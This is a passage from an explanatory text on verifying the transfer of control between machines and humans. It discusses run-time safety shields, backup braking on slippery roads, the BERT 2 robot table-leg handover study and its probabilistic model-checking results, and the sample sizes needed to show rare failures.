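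Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the real system differs significantly from the model. On packed snow, a car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared. If its backup still waited until 139 metres from the cones to brake, the car would hit them at about 85 km/h. Even with a perfect proof for a dry road, the engineers would need to know how reliably the car can detect a slippery one.

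After an intervention, the backup has to return control. Könighofer and colleagues study *shields*, which correct a system's unsafe outputs at run time while changing them as little as possible. Some shields are guaranteed to end each correction within a fixed number of steps.

They use traffic lights at a crossing of two roads to illustrate the problem. The two roads must never have green at once, and both must have red before green moves from one to the other. If a faulty controller orders green for both, the shield could give green to only one road. But if the controller next orders green for the other road, the shield has to intervene again to show red to both. Had it shown red to both at the start, it could have returned control one step sooner. Similarly, a driver may find it easier to take over from a car that is slowing gently in its lane than from one that is swerving suddenly.

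Könighofer and colleagues suggest showing human operators a list of safe choices before they act, with simple explanations of the shield's restrictions. Their case study is drone mission planning, where the operator has time to read the list. A driver approaching roadworks would do better with a single clear instruction.

### A robot handing over a table leg

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) checked a complete handoff with three methods. The robot, BERT 2, was helping a person assemble a table. It picked up an object, held it out and said it was ready. The person said they were ready too, looked at the object and pulled gently.

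The robot could release the object only if its sensors detected all three signs of readiness: the person's gaze, a hand on the object and a pull. Otherwise, it had to keep holding the object. The first rule was the guard and the second was the safe default, which was unusually good because a robot can hold a table leg for a long time without harm.

Two of the robot's requirements closely match the car's. The robot must not release the object if the person is not ready, and it must always decide within a time limit. Another requirement is that it release the object if the person is ready. Webster and colleagues also set a target of 95 per cent successful handovers in a factory, or 60 per cent in a research laboratory.

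They used a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely a model is to satisfy a property. They also ran the robot's real control software in a simulator, and asked ten volunteers to each attempt ten handovers with the real robot.

The model checker first gave a success rate of almost exactly 100 per cent. The calculation was correct for the formal model, but the model left out the possibility that the robot would drop the object. In the simulator, the robot sometimes did drop it, and the success rate was 80 per cent. With the volunteers, the robot succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts.

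Dropping was only part of the error. The formal model let the robot keep checking its sensors for up to 100 seconds, so one wrong reading hardly mattered. But the researchers had measured sensor failures per handover, and a failure usually ended the attempt. They changed the model to take one reading from each sensor and added the other failures they had found:

| Part of the handover | Chance that it works |
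|---|---|
| The robot detects the pull | 92.9% |
| The robot detects the hand | 96.9% |
| The robot keeps its grip | 98.0% |
| The control software does not crash | 99.8% |
| All four | 88.0% |

The adjusted simulator gave 87.8 per cent, which matched the experiment, but the researchers had taken most of the failure rates from that same experiment. The match shows that they had probably found the main causes of failure, but not that the model would predict the result with different people. The result also shows that the robot met the laboratory target but missed the factory one.

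The time requirement has better support. The robot met it in all 93 trials with usable recordings and in 499 of 500 simulations. The exception was a crash in the control software, which had no way to recover from that error. The simulations were worth running because, if the same crash occurred once in 500 real handovers, there would be an 83 per cent chance of not seeing it in 93 trials.

In the formal model, however, the two-second limit started only after the robot had determined that the person was ready. Meeting the limit therefore doesn't show how long the robot waits for someone who never becomes ready, which is the more important case for a takeover deadline.

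The evidence is weakest for people who aren't ready. The model checker gave a probability of 1.0 that the robot would not release the object to someone who wasn't ready. But Webster and colleagues had set the rate of false "ready" readings to zero because they observed none in their trials, where every volunteer was ready every time. They also modelled a person who always behaved correctly. The simulator recorded 53 passes out of 53, but its test defined readiness as whatever the sensors reported.

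In the model's original settings, each sensor had a 5 per cent chance of a wrong reading. If someone pulls on the object while looking away, the robot wrongly judges them ready when the gaze sensor is wrong and the other two are right, which happens in about 4.5 per cent of checks. If the robot repeats the check 20 times and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong release is about 60 per cent. So the repeated checking that made success almost certain would also have made the guard unreliable. Requiring several consecutive "ready" readings would reduce this risk but would slow the handover.

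### Evidence for the assumptions

Even a very good model needs numbers that only experiments can provide. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) calculate when control should pass between a person and a machine, with exactly one in control at any time. If the machine has not requested a handoff, the person's attempt to take over succeeds with probability *p*. In simplified form, the attempt is worthwhile if

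saving from human control ≥ cost of switching / *p*

The saving has to be at least 1.1 times the cost of switching when *p* is 0.9, and at least four times when *p* is 0.25. The best policy therefore depends heavily on *p*, which Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet calibrated against real operators.

Experiments on rare failures have to be large. If a car refuses control to every unready person in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it gives control to fewer than one unready person in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 trials without an error. The robot study had no trials with unready people. The participants would also have to be actually drowsy or distracted, so most of the trials would have to be in simulators or on closed tracks, where people may not behave as they do on a motorway at night.
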